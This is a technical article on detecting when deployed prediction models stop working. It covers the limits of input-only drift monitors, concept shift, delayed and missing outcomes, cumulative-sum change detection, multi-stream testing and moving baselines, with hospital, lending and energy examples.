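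Suppose a monitor reads $n$ inputs and raises an alarm if they fall in a set $A$ of suspicious patterns. Its false alarm rate is the chance of an alarm in normal conditions, and its *power* is the chance of an alarm in the crisis. If the inputs have the same joint distribution in both, then

$$\underbrace{P_{\text{crisis}}\bigl((X_1,\dots,X_n)\in A\bigr)}_{\text{power}}=\underbrace{P_{\text{normal}}\bigl((X_1,\dots,X_n)\in A\bigr)}_{\text{false alarm rate}}$$

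The argument holds for any choice of $A$. It therefore covers confidence, Mahalanobis distance, perplexity and disagreement within an ensemble, which are all computed by running the inputs through fixed models. More data don't help. A monitor that gives a false alarm in 5% of normal weeks will also sound in 5% of crisis weeks, so an alarm is no evidence of a crisis.

In the earlier epidemic example, the extra fevers revealed the new virus. Suppose instead that the virus displaces most of the other causes of fever. The hospital still sees 100 feverish patients a month with the same chart, but only 10 of them have bacterial sepsis instead of 30. Because the charts haven't changed, the model still gives each patient a 30% risk of sepsis. If doctors treat everyone above 20%, the share of treated patients who need treatment falls from 30% to 10%. Uncertainty estimates and drift detectors would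 miss this change. They would also miss a rise to 60 sepsis cases, which would leave the model understating the risk by half.

In practice the inputs may move slightly. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, gives a limit for that case. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that normal and crisis conditions give to any one event in the inputs. A detector's *balanced accuracy* is the average of its accuracy in normal conditions and its accuracy in the crisis, so guessing scores 50%. For a detector that reads only inputs,

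$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\tfrac12(1+\delta)$$

The best detector gets only 55% when $\delta=0.1$, and 50% with an AUROC of exactly 0.5 when $\delta=0$. Because $\delta$ describes everything the monitor has read, small changes in single inputs can add up over a large batch. The limit also applies to monitors that accumulate evidence over many days. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) starts from the $\delta=0$ case, which is an old result.

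In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested four monitors on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club. When Solozobov changed the loan outcomes but not the applications, none of the monitors' readings changed at all. This was inevitable because none of the monitors uses outcomes.

In another part of the test, Solozobov made the same changes to the applications twice, once with the original outcomes and once with altered ones. The changes raised the population stability index, a common measure of how far a distribution has moved, by up to 1.84. Lenders often treat 0.2 as a sign of drift, so the changes were easy to see. But the monitors used only the applications, which were identical in both versions, so a lender could not use them to determine whether the relationship between applications and outcomes had changed too.

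For a system that acts, the thing that changes may be the right action, not the right label. A robotaxi that stops at the curb of a quiet street is usually doing the right thing. If fire engines are about to need that street, it should keep moving, although its cameras show the same scene and it has identified every object correctly. (A system that pursues the wrong goal is a different problem.)

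### When some other input moves

The simplest response is to hope that the crisis changes something else the monitor tracks. The invented virus might bring in more patients, or older ones. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that monitors without outcome data rely on inputs often changing at the same time as their relationship to outcomes. That is a reasonable assumption for a large epidemic or a market crash, but the monitor can still miss the crisis when the inputs change only slightly and it has few independent cases to pool.

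Sanderink studied a model that ranks up to 100 AI-related US stocks by expected performance, using a simulation on market data from 2016 to 2025. The correlation between its ranking and the stocks' actual ranking over the next 90 days averaged about −0.07 in 2021, when traders rushed to buy meme stocks, and about zero in 2024. A rule based on the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, did slightly worse than chance at separating the model's bad days from its good ones (AUROC 0.449). Sanderink then trained a second model to predict the first one's error on each stock. Its predictions were useful for individual stocks, but when pooled across all the stocks, they identified bad days with an AUROC of only about 0.55.

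An index that relied mainly on the accuracy of recent rankings did better, with an AUROC of 0.721. But a trading rule that used the index earned less for the risk it took than trading on the model's rankings every day.

Pooling failed partly because stocks move together. If each stock's score has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two scores is $\rho$, the average of $N$ scores has variance

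$$\sigma^2\left[\frac1N+\left(1-\frac1N\right)\rho\right]$$

The average over 84 independent stocks would have a standard deviation of $0.11\sigma$. With a correlation of 0.2 between the stocks, it would be $0.46\sigma$, and adding more stocks could not bring it below $0.45\sigma$. Large samples are therefore less reassuring when the cases share a cause, such as patients in one outbreak or borrowers in one town. By contrast, pooling predicted errors over 10,000 nearly independent images detected blurring and similar corruption with an AUROC of 0.955. When Sanderink kept the images the same and changed only their labels, the AUROC was exactly 0.5.

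### Adding the missing variable

A concept shift often means that something important is missing from the inputs. Call it $Z$. Then

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_z P(Y\mid X,Z=z)\,P(Z=z\mid X)$$

If $P(Y\mid X,Z)$ is stable, any change in $P(Y\mid X)$ must come from a change in $Z$, which a monitor that tracks $Z$ can detect. A reliable test for the new virus would turn the hospital's concept shift into a covariate shift. The jump in positive tests would set off an alarm, but the model would still need outcome data to learn how positive tests relate to outcomes.

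French electricity demand in the winter of 2022–23 is an example. The war in Ukraine had cut gas supplies, many French nuclear plants were offline, and the government asked people to save energy. In *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023) found that demand from October 10 to March 1 was 10.6% below what a model trained on 2014–2018 data would have predicted from the temperature and the calendar. Those inputs would be the same for a cold Tuesday in January whether or not people were saving energy, so a monitor on them could not have detected the savings.

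When Doumèche and colleagues later searched five years of forecast errors for sudden changes, the two largest were the start of the savings period and the first Covid lockdown.

They then added mobile phone data that tracked how many people were at work. This lowered the average error of a model with fixed relationships from 3.5% to 3.3%. A method that kept updating itself on recent demand did much better, with an error of 1.9% without the phone data and 1.7% with them. The phone data would miss any electricity people saved without changing where they worked. The researchers could use the data only because they had records from earlier years to compare with demand.

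Sometimes the people who have the missing information have a reason not to share it. In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied US subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006 and sold to investors. As these sales grew, lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported, even if they knew other, worrying things about the borrower. A borrower from late in the period could therefore carry quite a different risk from an earlier borrower with the same reported data.

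A default model fitted to the early years therefore broke down in the later ones. It underpredicted defaults most for borrowers about whom the unreported information mattered most. An earlier version of the study by Rajan and colleagues identifies these as borrowers with little documentation or low credit scores. A drift monitor on the reported data could not have detected this part of the change, and if anything, the incentive was to make those data look better.

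The date is always available as an extra variable. Adding it formally turns every concept shift into a covariate shift, but it is useless as an alarm because the date also changes on days when nothing happens. Someone still has to learn from outcomes what the new date implies.

Something similar happened at Upstart, an online lending marketplace. Government stimulus lowered defaults on most kinds of loan in 2020, and defaults rose again when the stimulus ended in late 2021. In *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model*, the company's chief executive, Girouard (2022), wrote that its model still separated safer borrowers from riskier ones, but that the economy had changed default rates for all loans. In an episode of Upstart's *Leaders in Lending*, Paul Gu, now its chief technology officer, called the change from mid-2021 to mid-2022 dramatic and said it wasn't clear how to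 quantify it.

In response, the company created an index of how much the economy has raised defaults for a given pool of borrowers. According to Upstart (2026), its model includes calendar time as a variable and learns from first missed payments, which come three to five months before a default. A monitor that read only loan applications could not have calculated the index, which stood at 1.53 in November 2026, meaning that the economy had pushed defaults 53% above the long-run baseline.

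### Checking a sample of outcomes

A hospital could notice the invented virus without knowing every patient's outcome. If it ran a definitive test for sepsis on 30 patients with the affected chart, it would normally expect about nine cases, but with the virus it would expect three. At the normal rate, it would find three or fewer cases less than 1% of the time.

It is hard to know which patients to test. If 1% of patients have the affected chart, 30 random tests a month would include one of them about every three months. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) describes a method that divides a fixed number of checks between cases similar to those where the model has made large errors and kinds of case that nobody has checked lately. In simulations of a change that affected 1% of the input range, this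 method cut the average detection delay by about 39% compared with random checks.

The delay still depended heavily on the size of the change and how much of the range it affected. In one simulation, a shift about as large as the ordinary noise took around 120 rounds of checks to detect when it affected 1% of the range. A shift three times as large that affected 3% of the range took about seven rounds.

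Sampling can't help until outcomes exist, which may take a year or more for a loan. Someone then has to use those outcomes. A US regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, ran a stress test that helped set how much capital the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to hold. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) call the test a spectacular failure, and one of the two key problems they found was that the regulator had left the model and its parameters unchanged.

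### Alarms for harmless changes

A monitor that checks only inputs can also raise an alarm when the model is working well. Podkopaev and Ramdas give examples of such harmless shifts. In a simplified version of one, a reading is centered on −2 for healthy patients and on 2 for sick ones, with a standard deviation of 1. A model that calls everyone above 0 sick gets 2.3% of each group wrong. If the share of sick patients falls from 70% to 30%, the average reading drops from 0.8 to −0.8, and any decent drift monitor will raise an alarm even though the model's error rate is still 2.3%.

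With enough data, a test can also detect changes too small to matter. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply chain models in which every drift test was highly significant but none of the results was operationally meaningful. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) points out that such alarms waste effort, because staff have to collect outcomes to find out whether each one matters.

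Whether a shift is harmful is therefore a separate question from whether it is a covariate shift or a concept shift. At the invented hospital, where doctors treat everyone above 20%, all four combinations are possible:

| What changes | Monitor on inputs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic closes and sends over more routine cases | Alarm | None |
| Many frail patients arrive, of a kind rare in the training data | Alarm | More errors |
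| The true risk for one chart falls from 30% to 25% | Silent | None, since doctors should still treat |
| The true risk for one chart falls from 30% to 10% | Silent | Unnecessary treatment |

This is why newer methods test for a rise in harm instead of any change. Those that estimate errors from the inputs alone can ignore the case in the first row but will still miss the one in the last.

The operator also has to decide what counts as harm. In the last row, the model gives "no sepsis" a 70% probability for every patient with that chart. That answer used to be right for 70 patients in 100 and is now right for 90, so a monitor that tracks accuracy would record an improvement, while one that tracks the share of treatments that patients needed would record a fall from 30% to 10%. The 2023 survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* describes the connection between changed relationships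 and a model's loss as rather vague, and concludes that tracking loss is not a suitable way to detect such changes in general.

Using outcomes can still produce false alarms. In July and August 2025, Upstart's index rose modestly, and its model responded by approving fewer loans and raising interest rates. The index then fell back. Girouard saw no material deterioration in borrowers' credit, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*.

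American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reported that the share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6% in a quarter when applications were at a three-year high. Gu attributed the model's behavior partly to real economic volatility and partly to the model's design and sampling variance. Girouard told investors that "having a model that overreacts is better than having ones that underreact", because the model had corrected itself. Overreaction is easier to accept for a lender, which can approve more loans the next month, than for a hospital that switches off a working sepsis model.

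## Late and missing outcomes

The most reliable way to detect a harmful concept shift is to count the model's actual errors. In a crisis, the outcomes needed to count them may arrive too late, stop arriving, or exist only for some cases.

### How a crisis hides a model's errors

Suppose a lender makes 100 loans a day, collects the first payment after 30 days, and counts a loan as defaulted once a payment is 90 days overdue. If a recession begins today, the lender can't record a default on today's loans for 120 days. If its test needs 1,000 outcomes, it also has to wait for ten days' worth of loans:

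$$\text{total delay}=\underbrace{120}_{\text{label delay}}+\underbrace{1{,}000/100}_{\text{the test's own wait}}=130\text{ days}$$

By then the lender has made 13,000 loans with an outdated model. A test that needed half as many outcomes would save only five days. Older loans could give a warning about a month sooner, but those borrowers applied before the recession.

Many outcomes take even longer. Solozobov puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), insurance claims take months to years.

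*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) proves that a monitor's window has to grow by the full label delay. For example, if 1% of patients have a disease, a hospital needs a window of about 300 patients for a 95% chance of including one confirmed case. If results arrive 200 patients late, it needs about 500. If staff also test only one patient in ten, it needs about 3,200.

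An outcome can also be out of date when it arrives. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) compares how long outcomes take to arrive with how long conditions take to change. If an epidemic changes a hospital's patient population over 30 days and outcomes take 60 days, then on day 60 the monitor has outcomes only for patients from before the epidemic.

**Outcomes can change meaning.** Suppose 50 of every 1,000 borrowers normally miss payments. In a recession 150 can't pay, but the government lets borrowers pause their payments, and 120 of the 150 do. The lender records 30 missed payments, so its monitor shows an improvement. The other 120 may default months later, when the pause ends.

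Suspended testing causes a similar problem. If a hospital saves its tests for the sickest patients, the others have no confirmed outcome. If it then records untested patients as not having sepsis, some of the model's correct warnings will look like false alarms.

**Some outcomes never occur because of what the system did.** A lender doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If government aid made those applicants more likely to repay, the model could keep rejecting them without any recorded errors. Treatment can also hide outcomes, because early antibiotics may prevent the sepsis that a model predicted and make the prediction look wrong.

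Prati and de Faria describe a remedy for missing outcomes, in which the lender approves a random share of the applicants the model would reject. If the share is 5%, each of these loans represents 20 such applicants. Until a loan's outcome is known, their method uses the model's predicted probability, corrected with the outcomes already known. Early in a crisis, those outcomes still reflect the old conditions. In tests with delayed outcomes, the method recovered a model's recall (the share of positive cases it catches) on some real data sets, but only partly corrected other measures.

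### Testing for a rise in real errors

The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas raises an alarm when a lower bound on the model's error rate in use exceeds an upper bound on its normal error rate plus a tolerance. In one of their simulations, the upper bound, calculated from 1,000 cases with known outcomes, was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate. With that margin and a tolerance of 5 points, a model that is normally wrong 10% of the time would trigger an alarm once the lower bound exceeded 17.5%. Whenever an outcome arrives, the test compares it with the model's earlier prediction and updates the lower bound.

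A uniform delay postpones these updates without making false alarms more likely. But when conditions vary over time, the test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long period of low error delays an alarm. Suppose the model has had 1,000 outcomes at its normal error rate when a crisis raises the rate to 30%. The average won't reach 17.5% until another 600 outcomes arrive, and the lower bound will take longer to reach that level.

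Podkopaev and Ramdas describe getting around this by starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee. If each test has a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, the combined monitor is only guaranteed to run for an average of 20 steps before giving one. An operator who wants fewer false alarms has to make each test stricter, and therefore slower.

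Their main experiments showed that the test can ignore harmless changes, but did not simulate late outcomes. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it altered ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them did not consistently trigger an alarm. Moving the digits within the image did, although a person would arguably find this the mildest change. In a test with photographs and three levels of fog, only the thickest fog consistently triggered an alarm.

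### Predicting errors instead of waiting for them

Amoukou and colleagues replace the missing outcomes with a second model that flags cases where it predicts a large error by the first. They use labeled cases to choose one cutoff for a high real error and another for a high predicted error, so as to catch as many high-error cases as possible while keeping false positives to at most 20% of flagged cases. In use, the monitor subtracts the share of cases wrongly flagged in the old data from the share flagged in the new data. It raises an alarm if a lower bound on the difference exceeds an upper bound on the normal share of correctly flagged cases.

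The false alarm guarantee assumes that wrongly flagged cases do not become more common. This assumption held in about half of the experiments. In the rest, the increase was often below one percentage point.

They first tested the method on housing, bike rental, credit and health data. They removed most or all of one group from the training data, then gradually brought it back. The method caught 83% of the shifts that the same test caught when given the real errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error caught 67%, with 41% of its alarms false.

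Real changes were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained models to predict income from 2014 census data in one US state, then used them in other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. (They counted any rise in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been small.)

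Because the second model reads only the inputs, the method would still miss a pure concept shift.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Other methods estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its confidence. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes one called *average thresholded confidence*. Suppose the model got 900 of 1,000 old cases right. The method finds the confidence level that 900 of those cases exceeded, say 0.62. If only 700 of 1,000 new cases exceed 0.62, it estimates that accuracy has fallen to 70%. The confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, but for the estimate to be right, the share of cases above the threshold has to keep matching the accuracy.

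Garg and colleagues compared this method with four others. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy on altered photographs of animals. The photographs in the last column show kinds of animal that were missing from the training data, although the data included their broader categories.

| Method | What has to hold on the new data | Familiar kinds | New kinds |
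|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Confidence is still calibrated | 10.5 | 26.1 |
| Fall in average confidence | Accuracy falls by the same amount | 10.1 | 25.7 |
| Disagreement between two models | They disagree as often as the model is wrong | 9.9 | 23.5 |
| Reweighting by confidence | Cases with a given confidence are right as often as before | 11.1 | 27.0 |
| Average thresholded confidence | The share above the old threshold matches accuracy | 4.0 | 14.5 |

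Average thresholded confidence was the most accurate in both columns, but its error more than tripled on the new kinds of animal.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can work for every kind of shift, because the same inputs are compatible with different accuracies. Suppose a model predicts sepsis for every patient with a high reading. Among 1,000 normal patients, 240 have a high reading and 160 of those have sepsis, as do 40 of the 760 with a low reading. The model is wrong about 120 patients, or 12%. Then the number of high readings rises to 400 in 1,000. The new error rate depends on the reason:

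- If each reading carries the same risk as before, it is 16.5%.
- If sepsis has become more common but affects readings in the same way, it is 14.3%.
- If a new virus causes all the extra high readings and sepsis is no more common, it is 28%.

The readings and the model's confidence are identical in all three cases, so an estimate can be right only if someone knows or correctly guesses what kind of shift has happened. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, one confidence-based method typically overestimates performance under concept shift, so an operator who relied on it could keep using a failing model.

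### Getting outcomes sooner

A hospital can pay for a few outcomes now instead of waiting for all of them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small stream of true labels with a larger set of labels from another model. Suppose the other model's labels imply an error rate of 10% on the unchecked cases. On the cases that people checked, its labels imply 12%, but the true error rate is 25%. The estimate is then

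$$10\%+(25\%-12\%)=23\%$$

The correction comes from current cases, so the estimate is right on average even if the other model is poor. The estimate therefore works under concept shift, unlike methods that don't use outcomes.

Zhang and colleagues tested their monitor with one checked case and 15 unchecked cases per step. As images became noisier, the average error passed the tolerated limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the checked cases. A monitor with no true labels never raised an alarm. For a language model that began to receive harder questions, the error passed the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only checked cases did so at about step 530. Using the unchecked cases made the alarms about 30 to 40 steps earlier, but most of the delay remained.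 The settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would delay the alarms further.

In the language model test, the alarm came about 220 checked cases after the error passed the limit. At 20 minutes each, those checks would take an expert 73 hours. A hospital that already suspects a sudden change needs far fewer checks. If its model is normally wrong 10% of the time, 50 random checks will find 11 or more errors less than 1% of the time. If the error rate has risen to 30%, the chance of finding that many is about 92%. Those 50 checks would still take 17 hours, and doctors may have no time to spare.

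Choosing cases more carefully can reduce the number of checks. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) presents a method that selects cases to label when its accuracy estimate becomes too uncertain, but the method is designed for gradual shifts.

A spot check also has to supply information the model didn't have. A doctor who reads the same chart and hasn't heard of the new virus may make the same mistake. A definitive laboratory test would avoid that, but it uses supplies the hospital may need for treatment decisions.

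Even an expert can't know whether a new loan will default, so a lender has to rely on *proxy outcomes*, earlier events that usually predict the real one. Upstart uses first missed payments, and Solozobov reports that the payment company Stripe uses disputed charges as an early sign that its fraud model is getting worse. Proxies are easy to get because companies already record them, but a crisis can change what they mean. A payment holiday hides missed payments, and a wave of canceled flights could lead customers to dispute charges that weren't fraudulent.

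By randomly approving some applicants it would otherwise reject, a lender can learn whether they repay, though only after the usual delay. If it approves 15 of these applicants a day, half of them default, and each default costs $10,000, the information costs $75,000 a day. More of them would probably default in a recession, so the cost would rise while the lender was also losing money on its other loans.

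## How fast an alarm can sound, and how slow crises escape it

Even when a crisis changes the data a monitor reads, the monitor needs enough observations to distinguish the change from random variation. It needs only a few to detect a large, sudden change but can need thousands to detect a small one. If the monitor keeps updating its baseline, a change that builds up slowly may never trigger an alarm.

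### The cumulative-sum test

The oldest kind of monitor sounds an alarm when a single reading falls outside set limits. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace it to factory quality control in the 1920s and point out that it ignores earlier readings, which makes it slow to detect small changes. Suppose a hospital tracks one number, scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal conditions. An upper limit of 3.72 gives about one false alarm in 10,000 readings. If a crisis raises the mean to 0.5, the alarm takes an average of about 1,560 readings to sound.

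The *cumulative-sum test*, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence instead:

1. Decide what changed data would look like. Here, the mean would be 0.5.
2. For each new reading $x$, compute the log of how much likelier it is under the changed data than under the normal data. For these two bell curves, that is $0.5x-0.125$.
3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it goes negative.
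4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold $b$.

In symbols, where $p_{\text{normal}}$ and $p_{\text{changed}}$ give the probability density of a reading under the normal and the changed data,

$$\text{new total}=\max\bigl(0,\ \text{old total}+e(x)\bigr),\qquad e(x)=\log p_{\text{changed}}(x)-\log p_{\text{normal}}(x)$$

Readings of 0.2, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.9 would take the total to 0, 0.425, 0.1 and 0.425. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that this works because the sum of the evidence tends to fall before the change and rise after it. Here the sum falls by an average of 0.125 per reading in normal conditions and rises by the same average amount in the crisis. Because of the reset, a long calm period doesn't build up a deficit that readings from the crisis would first have to offset.

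### The trade between delay and false alarms

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and true alarms later. Let $\gamma$ be the average number of observations between false alarms, and let $D$ be the average evidence that each observation supplies after the change. (Formally, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new data and the old.) In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden proved that when $\gamma$ is very large, the shortest achievable delay is about

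$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\log\gamma}{D}$$

and that the cumulative-sum test achieves it. "Delay" here is the average wait after the least helpful possible run of earlier data. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, note that Lorden later co-wrote a popular book that discussed using change detection to respond quickly to a bioterrorist attack.

When a mean shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, $D=\delta^2/2$. The table uses $\gamma=10{,}000$ and converts the delay to time for three data rates.

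| Shift | Observations | One a minute | One an hour | One a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 minutes | 2 hours | 2 days |
| 0.5 | 74 | 1.2 hours | 3 days | 2.4 months |
| 0.1 | 1,840 | 1.3 days | 2.5 months | 5 years |
| *Average time between false alarms* | *10,000* | *7 days* | *14 months* | *27 years* |

Halving the shift quadruples the detection delay, while reducing false alarms adds much less. For a shift of 0.5, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 18 observations. A monitor that reads data every minute could therefore go from one false alarm a week to one every ten weeks and detect the shift about 18 minutes later.

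The times in the table assume independent observations. Readings taken a minute apart are often nearly identical, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent readings. A monitor that tracks errors also has to wait for labels to arrive.

The formula is only a rough guide at ordinary false alarm rates. Its delays are close to those from setting $b=\log\gamma$, or about 9.2 here. That threshold guarantees an average of at least 10,000 observations between false alarms, but the actual average is usually much higher, so the test is slower than it has to be. Halme and Koivunen explain that finding the exact threshold generally requires simulation. By a standard approximation, using the exact threshold would cut the delay to about 49 observations for a shift of 0.5 and about 600 for a shift of 0.1. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* describes a similar problem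 in machine learning monitors. Their designers often rely on loose limits, which make false alarm rates orders of magnitude lower than the operator was willing to accept.

The delay almost disappears when each observation contains a lot of evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's formula to a language model that starts making things up. With 33 measurements per token, $D$ is about 3.5, so the shortest delay is about 1.3 tokens if false alarms occur every 100 tokens, or several times per page.

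Lorden's result also assumes that the designer knows what the changed data will look like. If the test is designed for a shift of 0.5 and the real shift is 0.2, the total falls by an average of 0.025 per reading even after the change, and any alarm will be largely due to chance. A test designed for a small shift avoids this but responds more slowly to a large one.

The harm from an extra hour of delay also varies. Halme and Koivunen mention power grids, healthcare and financial markets, where one failure can set off others and the harm may grow exponentially. The best test for that case adds a small constant to the running total at every step, which favors faster detection of changes that would otherwise go undetected for a long time.

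### A thousand monitors at once

Operators run many monitors because an overall average can hide a serious change in one group. In *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) simulated a rise in pay for women under 36 who work in the private sector, about 10% of the population. A model that predicts income from census data became much less accurate for these women, while its overall accuracy barely changed.

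The same dilution also delays detection. If a tenth of patients shift by 0.5, the average for all patients shifts by 0.05, and a monitor on that average needs about 7,400 patients to detect the change. A monitor on the affected group needs only 74 of its members, or roughly 740 patients overall. But nobody knows beforehand which group will be affected, so the hospital has to monitor many groups.

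If 1,000 independent monitors each give a false alarm every 10,000 observations, the hospital gets one about every ten observations. To keep the overall gap at 10,000, each monitor needs a gap of ten million. The delay for a shift of 0.5 then rises from 74 observations to

$$\frac{\log(10{,}000\times1{,}000)}{0.125}\approx129$$

With hourly data, that is 5.4 days instead of about three. In the example above, the group's monitor would need about 1,290 patients in total, still far fewer than 7,400.

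Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, simulated 100 data streams over 400 observations. In some runs nothing changed, and in others 10 or 50 streams shifted by 0.5. They used a close relative of the cumulative-sum test and compared several ways of setting its threshold:

| Threshold for each stream | False alarm when nothing changes | Delay, 10 streams change | Delay, 50 streams change |
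|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the other streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| 100 times higher | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Falls as more streams show strong evidence | 3% | 85 | 77 |

The delay is the average number of observations before the test identified 80% of the changed streams. The rule in the last row suits a crisis well because it requires less evidence from each stream when the crisis affects more of them.

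Pooling the evidence can be faster still if the only question is whether anything has changed. If all 1,000 monitors shifted by 0.5 and were independent, their combined evidence would be 125 per step, and a pooled test designed for this shift would probably alarm at once. Dandapanthula and Ramdas found that pooled tests usually raised an alarm sooner, particularly when many streams changed together, although such tests do not identify which streams changed.

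An unfamiliar crisis makes pooling less efficient. Halme and Koivunen give a limit for $K$ streams that may each change by an unknown amount. The evidence needed rises from $\log\gamma$ to roughly

$$\log\gamma+\frac{K}{2}\log\log\gamma$$

For 100 streams and a $\gamma$ of 10,000, that is about 120 instead of 9.2. If all the streams shifted by 0.5, a pooled test would need around ten observations, which is still far fewer than 74, although a test designed with advance knowledge of the pattern would need only one. But as with Sanderink's stocks, streams that normally rise and fall together provide much less evidence than independent ones.

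### Baselines that move

The calculations so far assume a fixed baseline, but many monitors compare new data with the recent past, because patients, customers and equipment constantly change for harmless reasons. A monitor might use the last 30 days as its baseline, or start a new baseline whenever developers retrain the model. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) also describes systems that update the model continuously and have no drift detector. These can cope well with gradual change, but they raise no alarm.

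Suppose a monitor's baseline is a running average in which each new day gets a weight of 1/30. Then a signal starts to climb by 0.05 standard deviations a day. At first the gap between the signal and the baseline grows, but a larger gap also makes the baseline rise faster. Once the baseline is climbing by 0.05 a day too, the gap stops growing:

$$\frac{1}{30}\times\text{gap}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\text{gap}=1.5$$

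The gap never reaches an alarm threshold of 3. After a year the signal has risen more than 18 standard deviations, but the gap is still 1.5. With a fixed baseline, the gap reaches 3 on day 60. Monthly retraining has much the same effect as the running average, because the signal climbs by only 1.5 before each new baseline.

A cumulative-sum test on the gap detects some of these slow changes. The table leaves out daily noise and uses the version of the test tuned to a shift of 0.5, with a threshold of 9.2.

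| Daily climb | Fixed baseline, gap of 3 | Moving baseline, gap of 3 | Fixed baseline, cumulative sum | Moving baseline, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Day 60 | Never | Day 32 | Day 41 |
| 0.005 | Day 600 | Never | Day 136 | Never |

A steady gap of 1.5 adds up quickly in this test, but at the slower climb the gap settles at 0.15, which is too small for the test to accumulate. Real data are noisy, so an occasional day would exceed the limit of 3 by chance. This would happen on about one day in 15 with the gap stuck at 1.5, compared with one in 740 normally. An operator who counted those days instead of dismissing each as a blip would notice the increase.

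The length of the baseline is hard to choose. Khan and Sadaoui explain that short windows detect sudden changes better but can miss gradual ones, while long windows may miss rapid ones. In what they call *incremental drift*, the data pass through many intermediate stages, and the change from one stage to the next may not be statistically significant.

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed a method called ADWIN so that nobody has to guess the right length. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results, such as whether each prediction was wrong, and lets it grow while nothing changes. After each new result, it compares older and newer parts of the window. If their average error rates differ by more than a limit $\epsilon$, it signals a change and drops the older data. For a window of $n$ results split into parts of $n_0$ and $n_1$,

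$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\log\frac{4n}{\delta}},\qquad \frac1m=\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}$$

where $\delta$ controls the rate of false alarms. With $\delta=0.05$ and two halves of 1,000 results, the error rates have to differ by 11 percentage points. With halves of 10,000, a difference of 3.8 points is enough.

ADWIN would eventually detect a slow crisis, because its window keeps growing until the older and newer results differ enough to trigger an alarm. If the error rate climbed by one percentage point every 1,000 cases, the alarm would come after about 10,300 cases, when the rate had risen about ten points. ADWIN would then drop the oldest and best results, so the next change would be measured from a worse baseline. Someone who handled each alarm separately would have no record of the total rise.

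A moving baseline can be reasonable if the model is retrained at the same pace. A sepsis model retrained every month may stay accurate as the patients slowly change, and then no one needs an alarm about the model. But a hospital that also expected the monitor to detect a slowly growing epidemic would get no warning.

### Changes that no window can detect

In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) worked out exactly which changes drift detectors miss under common choices of window. If the two windows a monitor compares always contain the same overall mix of data, no statistic can tell them apart, however much the data vary within each window.

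| What the monitor compares | What it cannot detect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The latest window with the one just before it | Any pattern that repeats once per window | A weekly cycle, with week-long windows |
| The latest window with a fixed baseline | A later pattern that repeats once per window and averages out to the baseline | 20% of patients have a fever by day and none at night, against a baseline of 10%, with 24-hour windows |
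| The latest window with a baseline that keeps growing | Changes during the initial baseline period, if later data stay constant at its average | Fevers go from 5% to 15% while the hospital collects its first baseline, then stay at 10% |

Hinder and colleagues generated streams of 1,000 readings with these patterns and ran a standard test 500 times for each setup. The results matched the theory, except that the test missed a repeating pattern both with a pair of sliding windows and with a fixed baseline of 100 readings. It detected the pattern when the fixed baseline was extended to 150 readings.

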